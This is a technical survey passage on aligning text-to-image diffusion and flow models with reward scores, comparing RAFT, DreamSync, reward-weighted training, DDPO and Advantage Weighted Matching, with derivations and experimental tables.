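$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)} = \frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2 - \|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

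The sum over all steps compares the two models' probabilities for the path. On average it is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images, since two models may reach the same image by different paths. Computing the sum requires saving every partly denoised image and running the reference model on each one, which loses much of the convenience of separate stages. With a sampler that adds no noise, $\sigma_t$ is zero and the formula cannot be used. Dong and colleagues list no penalty coefficient among the settings for their image experiments.

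### RAFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5

In the main image experiment, from 2023, Dong and colleagues restored Stable Diffusion 1.5's ability to generate good images at 256 by 256 pixels. The model draws well at 512 by 512 but poorly at the smaller size, although its developers had used that size in an early stage of training. Dong and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. They used the ten CIFAR-10 class names as prompts (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and scored the images with a CLIP-based aesthetic predictor.

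Each round used all ten prompts with an acceptance ratio of 0.05. RAFT keeps the best image for each prompt, so this ratio requires 20 candidates per prompt. Each round therefore involves scoring 200 images and training a low-rank adapter on ten of them for 100 steps. Before training, the aesthetic score at the small size averaged 4.63 on the training prompts and 4.64 on held-out prompts, which were class names from the larger CIFAR-100 collection. Dong and colleagues report significant improvements on both sets.

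DDPO, the reinforcement-learning method of Black and colleagues, treats every denoising step as a decision and makes the steps that led to high rewards more likely. In a comparison with RAFT, DDPO reached similar scores but took 415 minutes to train on a single A40 graphics card, while RAFT took 8.4 minutes.

The fifty-fold difference deserves some caution. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) states that the results in the original DDPO paper came from a buggy implementation. It uses newer figures from DDPO's developers, which show an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. Dong and colleagues do not say which DDPO implementation they ran. The times also depend on when each run stopped.

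The test also uses only bare class names as prompts, including the held-out ones, so it doesn't measure counting, colours or the relation between two objects. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, and it was used both to select the training images and to measure the improvement. Recovering an old skill may also be easier for a model than learning a new one.

A second experiment does test prompt-following. At 512 by 512 pixels, Dong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 often followed the style words in a prompt but left out the objects. They used a CLIP score as the reward, with one prompt per round and 800 training steps. They showed sample images that matched the prompts better, but reported no average scores. The RAFT paper therefore shows that the loop takes little compute and can work on a diffusion model, but it offers little evidence about prompt-following in general.

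### DreamSync: thresholds and two judges

Sun and colleagues tested the loop on a much wider range of prompts. They gave PaLM 2, a language model, five handwritten examples at a time and asked for similar prompts in categories such as counting, food and spatial relations. This produced 28,250 prompts. PaLM 2 also wrote questions to check each image, about 8.5 per prompt, and removed questions without a clear answer. For a prompt about six baseball players who each hold a sheep in a field of flowers, the questions include how many sheep there are and whether the players are holding them.

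In each round, the generator draws eight images for each of 10,000 prompts. The model BLIP-2 answers questions about each image, and the faithfulness score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones. Another model, VILA, gives each image an aesthetic score. An image passes if its faithfulness score is at least 0.9 and its aesthetic score is at least 0.6. If several images for a prompt pass, only the one with the highest aesthetic score enters the training set, because otherwise easy prompts would contribute more images than hard ones.

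With a faithfulness threshold of 0.9, an image must get every question right if its prompt has fewer than ten questions. With nine questions, for example, one wrong answer gives 0.89, and the image fails.

The training step fits a rank-128 adapter to the 2,000 to 3,000 remaining images, which takes about four hours on four graphics cards for SDXL. Sun and colleagues repeated the cycle three times and stopped because the improvements were getting smaller. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, their detailed settings list slightly lower thresholds, 0.85 and 0.5.

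In the first round, more than 25% of the prompts produced at least one image that passed. The share rose in later rounds but stayed between 20% and 30%, so roughly 70% of the prompts still contributed nothing at the end. Some prompts produce passing images easily and others almost never do, but if every image had the same chance of passing, a 25% success rate over eight attempts would mean a 3.5% chance per image.

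The evaluation used two sets of prompts with automatically generated questions. TIFA has about 4,000 prompts in the same categories as the training prompts, and BLIP-2 again answers the questions. DSG has 1,060 prompts from independent sources, and a different model, PaLI, answers the questions. DPOK, like DDPO, is a reinforcement-learning method for diffusion models. All scores are percentages.

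| Model | TIFA, answers correct | TIFA, images with every answer correct | DSG, answers correct | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76.6 | 33.6 | 72.0 | 44.6 |
| with DPOK | 76.4 | 33.8 | 70.3 | 46.5 |
| with DDPO | 76.7 | 34.4 | 70.0 | 43.5 |
| with DreamSync | 77.6 | 35.3 | 73.2 | 44.9 |
| SDXL | 83.5 | 45.5 | 83.4 | 60.9 |
| with DreamSync | 85.2 | 49.2 | 86.3 | 64.3 |

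On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DreamSync was the only one of the three methods that improved the DSG result. DPOK produced the most attractive images but followed the independent prompts less well than the model before fine-tuning. The TIFA comparison somewhat favours DreamSync, because DreamSync's training prompts cover TIFA's categories and its training images were selected using BLIP-2. The gap is wider in the DSG comparison, which has neither problem.

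DreamSync's gains are small compared with the difference between the two base models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DreamSync still scores 5.9 points below plain SDXL on TIFA. Somewhat surprisingly, SDXL also gained more on every measure in the table, possibly because it can produce better training examples for itself, although the filtering thresholds also differed between the two models.

Sun and colleagues checked whether the model had only learned to score well with BLIP-2. When PaLI answered the TIFA questions instead, SDXL's score rose from 90.09 to 92.02, about the same improvement as with BLIP-2. ImageReward, which was not used to select images, also gave the tuned model higher scores (0.837 versus 0.702 on the DSG prompts).

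They also removed each judge in turn and trained SDXL for one round.

| Judges in the filter | TIFA, answers correct | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 83.5 | 60.9 |
| BLIP-2 only | 84.8 | 61.9 |
| VILA only | 83.8 | 61.7 |
| Both | 84.7 | 62.8 |

Selecting for faithfulness alone made the images about as attractive as selecting for beauty did, and Sun and colleagues suggest that an image may look better when it matches its prompt. Selecting for beauty alone hardly improved faithfulness. Adding the aesthetic judge lowered faithfulness by at most 0.1 points, so the two goals did not conflict here. A single round with both judges raised SDXL's TIFA score by 1.2 points, out of the 1.7 it gained in three rounds.

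Three raters per image answered 8,183 detailed questions about images for the DSG prompts, and the share of correct details rose from 70.9% to 74.3%. When three members of the research team compared whole images side by side for 200 prompts, the result was a tie, at 50.08 to 49.92. They most often could not tell which image matched the prompt better, and all three agreed on only 42.5% of the prompts. The two findings are compatible because, with about eight questions per image, a rise of 3.4 points means roughly one more correct detail in every four images, which is easy to miss in a side-by-side comparison.

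The tuned SDXL still mixed up the attributes of different objects and drew the wrong number of fish, and shadows and fine textures became worse in a few images. For the prompt "the eye of the planet Jupiter", SDXL drew a human eye. Each round of tuning added more features of the planet, but the model never produced the right picture.

### What each rule does with a hard prompt

RAFT and DreamSync both keep at most one image per prompt, but they treat hard prompts differently. Dong and colleagues also describe a rule that ranks all the images in a round together, regardless of prompt, and keeps the top share. A small example brings out the differences. Suppose the model draws eight candidates for an easy prompt, "a dog on a lawn", and eight for a hard one, "a blue cube balanced on a red cone". The scores are:

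- easy: 0.96, 0.94, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80
- hard: 0.62, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.40, 0.36, 0.33, 0.30

| Rule | Kept for the easy prompt | Kept for the hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Top one per prompt | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Every image scoring at least 0.90 | 0.96, 0.94, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90 | none |
| Best image per prompt, if at least 0.90 | 0.96 | none |
| Top eighth of the pool | 0.96, 0.94 | none |

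Loosening the selection doesn't easily fix this. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 lets in one image of the cube, but also all eight dog images. Under the pool rule, the developer would have to keep nine of the sixteen images to include one of the cube.

The model also has more to gain from the dropped prompt. The best cube picture scores 0.19 above the average for its prompt, while the best dog picture scores only 0.06 above its own average. If the score measures partial success, such as the right shapes in the wrong position, the cube picture, at 0.62, could teach the model something. But if it shows the cube beside the cone, training on it also teaches the model that "balanced on" can mean "next to". RAFT trains on the picture despite this risk, which DreamSync avoids by discarding it.

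Applying one threshold to all images, or keeping a top share of the whole pool, also requires scores that are comparable across prompts. Scorers trained on comparisons within a prompt may not provide them, so Dong and colleagues used the per-prompt rule for their language model. They consider ranking the whole pool more efficient when scores are comparable. DreamSync's share of correct answers is easier to compare across prompts, but it still favours short ones. If the model gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently, an image with four details is fully correct 81% of the time and one with twelve details only 54% of the time. The filtered training set therefore contains a larger share of simple prompts than the original collection.

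If a filtering rule drops hard prompts, later rounds train the model mostly on things it already does well, so the average score can rise without any improvement on the hardest prompts. Hard prompts may still benefit indirectly, since the rising pass rate in DreamSync suggests that training on prompts that passed helped the model with some that had failed.

### Prompts the model never gets right

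Let $\delta$ be the chance that a single sample satisfies the prompt. If $\delta$ is 1%, eight candidates include a good image only 8% of the time, and a developer needs 69 candidates for an even chance of getting one. Sun and colleagues state more generally that the number of candidates has to grow in proportion to $1/\delta$, and that the method cannot be expected to help a model that never succeeds. A pass-or-fail scorer gives every image from such a model the same score, so there is no better example to copy.

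A scorer with finer grades will still rank the failed images, but perhaps by irrelevant features. In *DiffExp*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO on the single prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", using ImageReward as the scorer. The model kept drawing dolphins without bicycles. Training changed the style of the images but did not improve their match with the prompt. RAFT could have the same problem because it always selects some images, even when they all fail.

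Methods that use the scorer's gradient depend less on finding a good example. The gradient shows how to change the pixels of even a poor image to raise its score, and training can pass that signal back through the denoising steps. *DiT-Air* (2025) used this approach to train on the 2,000 prompts with the lowest scores, which a threshold would throw out. It had to stop training early because the scorer sometimes gave very high scores to poor images.

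Another remedy is to make the candidates more varied. Chae and colleagues change only the generation step of training, in two ways. One is to keep guidance, which reduces variety, very low at the start of denoising and then switch to an ordinary scale of 5.0 or 7.5. They tried three switching points, and the earliest, after the first tenth of the 1,000 noise levels, worked best. Switching later degraded the images. Because the composition takes shape early, even a short period of weak guidance can vary it.

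The other change emphasises one randomly chosen word of the prompt. A text encoder turns each word into a vector $e_i$, and Chae and colleagues push it away from the corresponding vector $e_\varnothing$ for an empty prompt:

$$e_i \leftarrow e_\varnothing + w\,(e_i - e_\varnothing), \qquad w \text{ drawn uniformly from } [1,\,1.2]$$

If the random choice is "bike", a bicycle becomes more likely to appear in the picture. The scorer can then reward that picture, and the model can learn from it. Chae and colleagues use both changes only when generating training samples, during the first three quarters of fine-tuning, and test the model with ordinary sampling.

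Chae and colleagues tried the two changes with DDPO and with AlignProp, a method that uses the scorer's gradient. With the changes, both methods needed about 20% fewer samples to reach the same reward. The training prompts were 45 animal names, used alone for the aesthetic scorer and combined with three activities for PickScore. The advantage held for new animals and activities, and scores from ImageReward, which was not used in training, were also higher. On 58 difficult prompts from DrawBench, AlignProp with the changes could draw scenes such as a magnifying glass over a page of a Batman comic, where plain AlignProp left out the glass.

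Chae and colleagues did not test their changes with selection methods such as RAFT or DreamSync. Combining them looks straightforward, because a developer can generate an image with the altered guidance and wording, then train on it with the original prompt. Dong and colleagues similarly suggest adding helpful context to the prompt during generation. Wider exploration may need a larger $K$ to improve results, as a higher sampling temperature did in Dong and colleagues' language-model tests. Emphasising a word by at most 20% will probably help with a bicycle that the model sometimes draws, but do little for an object it has never learned to draw.

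## Reward-weighted likelihood training

Keeping only the best candidate discards much of what the scorer measured. In the earlier example with eight pictures of a dog on a lawn, RAFT trains on the one that scored 0.96 and ignores the one that scored 0.94, although they are probably about equally good. Reward-weighted training keeps all eight and multiplies each picture's denoising loss by a weight that grows with its reward.

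### What the weighted loss teaches the model

For a flow model, the weighted loss is

$$L_w = \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x_0\sim q(\cdot\mid c),\;t,\;\epsilon}\left[\,w(x_0,c)\,\left\|v_\theta(z_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $q(x_0\mid c)$ is the distribution of the candidates, which usually come from the current model. The weight $w$ can't be negative. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, prove that a model which fits this loss perfectly will generate images from a new distribution:

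$$p_{\text{new}}(x_0\mid c)=\frac{w(x_0,c)\,q(x_0\mid c)}{Z(c)},\qquad Z(c)=\int w(x_0,c)\,q(x_0\mid c)\,dx_0$$

The proof is short. Take one prompt and write $\ell_\theta(x_0)$ for the ordinary denoising loss of image $x_0$, averaged over noise levels and noise. Multiplying and dividing by $Z$ gives

$$\int w\,q\,\ell_\theta\,dx_0 \;=\; Z\int \frac{w\,q}{Z}\,\ell_\theta\,dx_0 \;=\; Z\int p_{\text{new}}\,\ell_\theta\,dx_0$$

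The right-hand side is the ordinary loss on images drawn from $p_{\text{new}}$, multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the network, so the same network minimises both sides. Since a model learns to reproduce the distribution of its training images under the ordinary loss, it learns to reproduce $p_{\text{new}}$ under weighted training on $q$. The argument also applies to the noise-prediction loss.

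One can also see the effect at a single noisy image $z$. Many different finished images could have produced $z$ once noise was added, and the best prediction is an average of the directions that belong to them. With weights, the average becomes

$$v^*(z,t,c)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[w\,(\epsilon-x_0)\mid z\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[w\mid z\right]}$$

The high-reward images count for more, so each denoising step leans a little further towards them.

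The result assumes unlimited samples and a network that reaches the minimum of its training loss. With a few candidates per prompt and a few hundred updates, the model will move only part of the way toward this ideal solution, and it may memorise individual images.

The factor $Z(c)$ is constant for each prompt but varies between prompts, so training on many prompts gives some more influence than others. If the average weight is 0.9 for an easy prompt and 0.3 for a hard one, the easy prompt has three times the influence. This bias is a milder form of the one that thresholds introduce. A developer can remove it by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights for its prompt.

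Hard selection is a special case in which every weight is zero or one. A threshold rule gives weight 1 to images that score at least $C$ and 0 to the rest, so $p_{\text{new}}$ is the model's distribution restricted to the images with weight 1. Under RAFT's rule, an image's weight also depends on the other candidates. On average, an image with reward $r$ gets weight $F(r)^{n-1}$, the probability that $n-1$ other independent samples all score lower. Using that average in the formula gives exactly the best-of-n distribution. RAFT and soft weighting therefore share the same training step and differ in the shape of the function $w$.

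### Human labels and a learned weight

Lee and colleagues applied the weighted loss to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in early 2023. They combined 25 objects with colours, numbers and backgrounds to make about 2,700 prompts, such as "two green dogs in a city", and generated 27,528 images. Labellers marked each image as good or bad, depending on whether it matched the prompt. They marked about 70% of the images for colour prompts as good, but only about 36% of those for prompts that combined several requirements.

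The reward model is a small network that takes CLIP's image and text vectors as input. The developers trained it to predict the labels and added a second task to improve it. For an image labelled good, they created wrong prompts by changing the colour, number or background, and trained the network to give the original prompt the highest score. On prompts with objects it had never seen, the reward model agreed with human preferences about 80% of the time.

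Its output lies between 0 and 1, and Lee and colleagues used it directly as the weight:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[-r(x_0,c)\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre-training}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\right]$$

In practice, the denoising loss replaces $-\log p_\theta$. The second term is the ordinary training loss on 625,000 captioned web images, which discourages the model from overfitting to its own rather uniform output. Half of each batch came from these web images and the rest from generated ones. The generated images included 16,000 extra images that no human had labelled, because the reward model could weight them.

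Nine raters compared sets of images from the tuned and original models for 120 test prompts. In 50% of the comparisons, at least seven raters preferred the tuned model's match with the prompt. For image quality, at least seven preferred the original model in 15% of the comparisons and the tuned model in 10%. Lee and colleagues also used their own reward and FID (lower is better) to measure what each part of the training data contributed.

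| Training data | FID | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled and unlabelled images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Labelled, unlabelled and pre-training images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

The unlabelled images improved both FID and reward, probably because a larger set is harder to memorise. Adding the pre-training images then lowered FID from 21.02 to 16.76 without reducing reward. This reversed about a third of the total increase over the original model's FID of 13.97.

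The tuned model sometimes produced over-saturated or unrealistic images, repeated objects, or generated very similar images for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues suspect that images with strong colours received high scores in the training set. Their labellers judged mainly whether an image matched its prompt, so the reward weights did not penalise garish colour.

They also tried search without training, generating 16 images per prompt with the original model and keeping the four with the highest scores. The tuned model's ordinary samples matched the prompt slightly better than these selected images (20% wins against 10% losses) but looked worse (3% against 20%). A win again required at least seven of nine votes.

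### Exponential weights and temperature

Using the reward as the weight works only if zero is a meaningful score. Suppose four candidates score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Weights proportional to the rewards raise the average reward from 0.50 to 0.60. If the scorer added 1 to every reward, the ranking and the gaps would be unchanged, but the gain would shrink from 0.10 to 0.03. The method fails with a scorer such as ImageReward, which can return negative numbers.

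Most later work uses exponential weights instead:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/T)}$$

The sum runs over the candidates for one prompt. Adding a constant to all their rewards multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the weights don't change. A very high temperature $T$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a temperature close to zero gives almost all the weight to the top image, as RAFT does. Papers often use the inverse, $1/T$, instead. Fan and colleagues call their inverse parameter $\tau$ a temperature, although a larger $\tau$ makes the selection greedier.

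For the same four candidates, two temperatures give very different training sets:

| Rule | Weight of 0.8 | Weight of 0.6 | Weight of 0.4 | Weight of 0.2 | Weighted average reward | Effective number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| $T=0.5$ | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| $T=0.1$ | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
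| Top image only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.0 |

The last column measures how many equally weighted images would give an equally steady average. If each image contributes independent noise of variance $s^2$ to the training signal, a weighted average has variance $s^2\sum_i w_i^2$, while an equal average of $m$ images has variance $s^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

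At $T=0.1$, the developer generates four images and gets roughly the training value of 1.3.

The same calculation can help decide when soft weights are worth using instead of best-of-n. If a prompt has many candidates whose rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, exponential weights raise the average reward by $g=\sigma/T$ standard deviations and reduce the effective number of samples to a fraction $e^{-g^2}$ of the total, compared with $1/n$ for best-of-n.

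| Rise in average reward | Effective share with exponential weights | Effective share with best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 $\sigma$ | 35% | 25% ($n=4$) |
| 1.42 $\sigma$ | 13% | 12.5% ($n=8$) |
| 2.07 $\sigma$ | 1.4% | 3.1% ($n=32$) |

Soft weights make better use of the candidates when selection is weak, but this advantage disappears at about best-of-8. With stronger selection, a few exceptionally high scores dominate the exponential weights. Soft weighting also takes more computation per round because the developer trains on every candidate, including those with weights near zero.

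The temperature $T$ has the same unit as the reward, so a setting that works for one scorer can be useless for another. It has to suit the spread of rewards among images for the same prompt. Exponential weights lead to the same target distribution as particle search with $\lambda=1/T$, so weighting images that already come from an ideal particle search would count the reward twice.

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on a small model that generated handwritten digits and was rewarded for drawing even numbers. Weights that favored high-reward samples more strongly produced a higher reward and less varied digits. Repeated rounds compound the weights and can narrow the output much further.

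They also compared soft weighting with RAFT on Stable Diffusion 3, using the prompt "a cat in the sky" and a CLIP score as the reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, soft weighting raised the score from 28.69 to 33.63, while RAFT reached only 29.30. Diversity, measured as the average distance between the images' CLIP vectors, fell from 4.78 to 3.47 with soft weighting and to 2.05 with RAFT. RAFT's larger drop makes sense, since it trains on fewer distinct images. But the averages come from 64 images for a single prompt, and RAFT's very small gain in score may reflect its settings in this test more than its selection rule.

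### The comparison with policy gradients

Black and colleagues ran the best-known test of reward-weighted training in 2023, as a baseline for DDPO. DDPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning it directly estimates how to change the network to increase the average reward. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried both exponential weights, with an inverse temperature of 0.2, and a cutoff that kept the top tenth of the images for each prompt and weighted them equally.

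The three tasks were to make images that compress into small files, to make images that compress into large ones, and to raise the aesthetic score. The file-size tasks used the names of 398 animals as prompts, and the aesthetic task used the names of 45 common animals. File size is a convenient test because captions rarely mention it, so a user can't ask for it in a prompt.

DDPO clearly outperformed both weighted variants on all three tasks for the same number of scored images. Black and colleagues plot the margin as curves without giving figures. They found that the two variants performed about equally well, and they recommend the cutoff variant because it is simpler and needs less computation.

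Besides using different losses, the two methods differed in how often they generated new images. Reward-weighted training generated 10,000 images per round and then made 400 updates, whereas DDPO generated 256 images and made at most four. After 50,000 scored images, the weighted model had gone through five rounds and DDPO about 195, so DDPO nearly always learned from fresh images. To check whether this explained DDPO's higher reward, Black and colleagues varied how often the weighted method generated new images. More frequent rounds improved its results up to a point and then made them worse. The weighted method did not reach DDPO's final reward at any setting.

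The choice of temperature may have hurt the exponential variant. Black and colleagues list a single inverse temperature for all tasks, though file sizes and aesthetic scores have different units. If the rewards for a prompt had a standard deviation of 1, an inverse temperature of 0.2 would raise the average reward of the weighted training images by only 0.2, while keeping only the top tenth of images would raise it by about 1.75. But the cutoff variant also performed worse than DDPO, so weak selection can't be the whole explanation.

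Guidance caused another problem. At first, the reward-weighted loss trained only the prediction made with the prompt, not the one made with a blank condition. This worked for one round, then quickly damaged the model. Black and colleagues suspect that each update upset the balance between the two predictions, so the next round trained on worse images. Training the combined prediction, with a guidance scale of 5, solved the problem.

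### Two approximations

Black and colleagues explain DDPO's advantage by two approximations in reward-weighted training, one on top of the other.

The regression step comes first. Instead of maximising the reward directly, weighted training fits the model to the target distribution $p^*=q\,e^{r/T}/Z$, which, as in particle search, trades reward against divergence from the sampling distribution. It does so by minimising

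$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)=\text{constant}-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim q}\left[e^{r(x_0,c)/T}\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\right]$$

The last term is a log-likelihood with exponential weights. The increase in reward from maximising it is limited by the target and by how closely the network can fit that target.

The other approximation replaces $\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$, which cannot be calculated exactly, with the denoising loss, which comes from a bound on the likelihood. Black and colleagues conclude that the procedure has no proper theoretical justification for diffusion models and optimises the reward only very approximately. DDPO avoids this problem by using the probabilities of single denoising steps, which are easy to calculate.

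Fan and colleagues' theorem weakens the second part of this explanation because its proof doesn't use the likelihood. A network that fits the weighted denoising loss perfectly produces the right distribution, whether or not the loss is a tight bound. The bound can still matter for real models, which all fit imperfectly, because the denoising loss and the likelihood penalise errors differently.

Another difference, which may matter more, is that DDPO subtracts the average reward for a prompt, so an image that scores below average makes the steps that produced it less likely. In reward-weighted training, even a poor image with a small weight pulls the model slightly towards it. The 2023 comparison doesn't separate this effect from the choice of loss.

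### Advantage Weighted Matching

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a later method, keeps the denoising loss and changes the weights. Xue, Ge and colleagues argue that DDPO also trains on a kind of denoising loss, but with a noisier target. A DDPO update compares the network's prediction with the slightly less noisy image that the sampler produced at the next step, rather than with the finished image as in ordinary training.

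In an idealised setting that ignores errors from taking finite steps, they prove that both targets lead to the same best predictor. The noisy target has more variance, however. For a step from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$, the extra variance per pixel is

$$\kappa(s,t)=\frac{(1-t)^2s^2}{t^2\left(t^2(1-s)^2-s^2(1-t)^2\right)}$$

Starting at $t=0.5$, a step down to 0.4 adds 3.2 to the target's variance, a step to 0.45 adds 8.1 and a step to 0.49 adds 48. The variance of the clean target at that noise level is at most 4 on average. Xue and colleagues checked the effect by training models from scratch on CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet images. Models trained on noisy targets learned more slowly and had worse FID.

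Their own method works as follows:

1. Generate 24 images for a prompt with the current model and score them.
2. Subtract the prompt's average reward from each score and divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in the batch. The result is the image's advantage, $A_i$.
3. Add fresh noise to each finished image at six noise levels, and calculate the ordinary flow loss.
4. Multiply the loss by $A_i$, add a penalty for departing from a slowly updated copy of the model, and make one update.
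5. Discard the images and start again.

Training moves the model toward images with above-average rewards and away from the others. Fan and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover these weights, because some are negative and their average for each prompt is zero, so the formula for $p_{\text{new}}$ would divide by zero. The method is better understood as a policy gradient that uses the denoising loss in place of the likelihood.

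Training needs only finished images, so the developer can use any sampler. Xue and colleagues generated images in 14 steps without guidance, which also avoids the balance problem that Black and colleagues had. Xue's team trained low-rank adapters on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX, and compared the results with Flow-GRPO, which adapts DDPO to flow models. The text-rendering reward measures how accurately software reads the requested words in the image.

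| Model and reward | Before training | Flow-GRPO | Advantage Weighted Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text rendering | 0.59 | 0.89 in 416 GPU hours | 0.92 in 22 hours |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 21.72 | 23.01 in 956 hours | 23.11 in 28 hours |
| FLUX, text rendering | 0.59 | 0.95 in 344 hours | 0.95 in 40 hours |
| FLUX, PickScore | 22.20 | 23.08 in 339 hours | 23.08 in 50 hours |

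Xue and colleagues' method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.985, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO. They report that it reached 0.95 in about one-seventeenth of Flow-GRPO's computing time, though one of their figure captions gives a speed-up of only eightfold.

The main results measure the same rewards that the models trained on, so they show how fast a score can rise but give little evidence about over-optimisation. Some of the saving may also come from sampling without guidance, since guidance normally requires two predictions at every step. Still, these figures would be hard to explain if the denoising loss were a large disadvantage. Xue and colleagues also found that simpler weights on the noise levels worked better than those the likelihood bound prescribes.

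Advantage Weighted Matching includes no experiments on reward-weighted training with only positive weights. Unlike Black and colleagues' weighted baseline, its method generates new images for every update and learns from poor images as well as good ones. Either change, or the newer base models, could account for much of the improvement over the 2023 results.

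## How much of the search gain fine-tuning keeps

Fine-tuning on selected samples is meant to make a single sample as good as one found by search, but it usually keeps only part of the search gain. In the experiments below, the fraction kept ranges from below zero to several hundred per cent, partly because the training methods differ and partly because the studies measured the search and the tuned model differently.

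### A fair measurement

The three averages used to compute the retained fraction should all come from the same prompts, scorer, sampler, number of steps and guidance scale. Stronger guidance alone can raise a CLIP score, so a tuned model tested at a guidance scale of 7.5 could score higher than the original model tested at 5 even if the training had no effect.

With best-of-n, two of the averages come from the training candidates. The mean reward over all candidates estimates the single-sample reward, and the mean over the winners gives the searched reward. With particle search, estimating the single-sample reward requires separate single samples, because resampling has already changed the candidates.

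The developer should repeat the measurement, including the search, on prompts not used in training, and report the two fractions separately. If fine-tuning keeps 75% of the search gain on training prompts and 45% on new ones, the model has fitted its examples fairly well, but much of what it learned applies only to the training prompts. If both fractions are low, the training step probably did too little.

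Small tests give unreliable estimates of the retained fraction. In the earlier example, single samples average 0.50 and best-of-8 averages 0.70, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 within each prompt. With one image per model for each of 100 prompts, the measured rise has a standard error of about 0.02, or ten percentage points of the retained fraction. With four images per model for each of 500 prompts, the standard error falls to about two points.

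Part of the search gain is only scoring error, as much as half if true quality and scoring error vary equally. In that case, a tuned model that learned all of the extra quality and none of the errors that raised the winners' scores would show a retained fraction of 50%, even though viewers would see no loss of quality. Rescoring both the winners and the tuned model's images with a second scorer that wasn't used in the selection helps correct for this.

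It is also useful to train a control copy of the model on a random candidate for each prompt instead of the winner. Any rise in that copy's reward comes from training on the model's own images, not from selection.

### A worked case from a language model

Dong and colleagues report enough numbers for the calculation in their RAFT experiments on text, but not in those on Stable Diffusion, where they give no score for the best of K candidates. Their starting text model, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, scored 0.772 on held-out prompts. They varied the sampling temperature and K, and ran each version until the reward levelled off.

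| Sampling temperature | K | Initial best-of-K | Converged model | Search gain | Rise | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 3.41 | 2.198 | 2.638 | 1.426 | 54% |
| 0.85 | 8 | 2.91 | 2.180 | 2.138 | 1.408 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 8 | 2.48 | 2.143 | 1.708 | 1.371 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 32 | 3.43 | 2.294 | 2.658 | 1.522 | 57% |

The model that kept the largest fraction of the search gain had the lowest final reward, so a developer maximising that fraction would have picked the wrong model. At temperature 1.0, increasing the number of candidates (K) from 8 to 32 raised the reward of the samples selected by search by 0.95 but that of the converged model by only 0.15, so the retained fraction fell even though the model improved. In 100 blind comparisons, human raters preferred the K = 32 model 40 times and the K = 8 model 24 times, with 36 ties.

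The 80% is also too high. Dong and colleagues tested every model at temperature 0.7, so only the first row, at 54%, compares searched and single answers from the same sampler. At temperature 1.0, the starting model's single answers probably scored below 0.772. If rewards are roughly normal, the difference of 0.95 between best-of-8 and best-of-32 at that temperature implies a standard deviation of 1.47 and a single-sample average of about 0.39. The search gains would then be about 2.09 for best-of-8 and 3.04 for best-of-32. If training helped as much at temperature 1.0 as it did at 0.7, it would have kept about 66% and 50% of those gains, respectively.

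These figures also describe whole training runs. With eight candidates at temperature 1.0, the model needed 15 to 18 rounds to converge, and each round ran a new search with an improved model. If every round had contributed equally to the 80%, each would have added about 5% of the first search gain. The early rounds presumably contributed more, but a single round can't have kept close to 80%.

By a rough estimate, more than ten rounds of training gained about as much as sampling two extra answers per prompt from the untrained model and keeping the best of the three. The best-of-8 result in the first row implies a standard deviation of about 1.85 at temperature 0.7, so best-of-3 from the untrained model would average about 2.34, slightly more than any of the four converged models.

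Image models may behave differently, not least because they usually sample with guidance.

### Where the rest of the gain goes

In theory, a network that has unlimited data and fits the selected samples perfectly keeps the whole search gain. A real training run can fall short because it has too few selected samples. The network can then lower its denoising loss by memorising them, which does little to improve its output for other prompts. *BoKDiff* (Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Yazdani-Jahromi and Ozmen Garibay, 2025) applies the RAFT loop to drug-like molecules and trains on the winners for only 128 proteins at a time. Doubling that number gave inconsistent gains, and some measures got worse, so more data doesn't always solve the problem.

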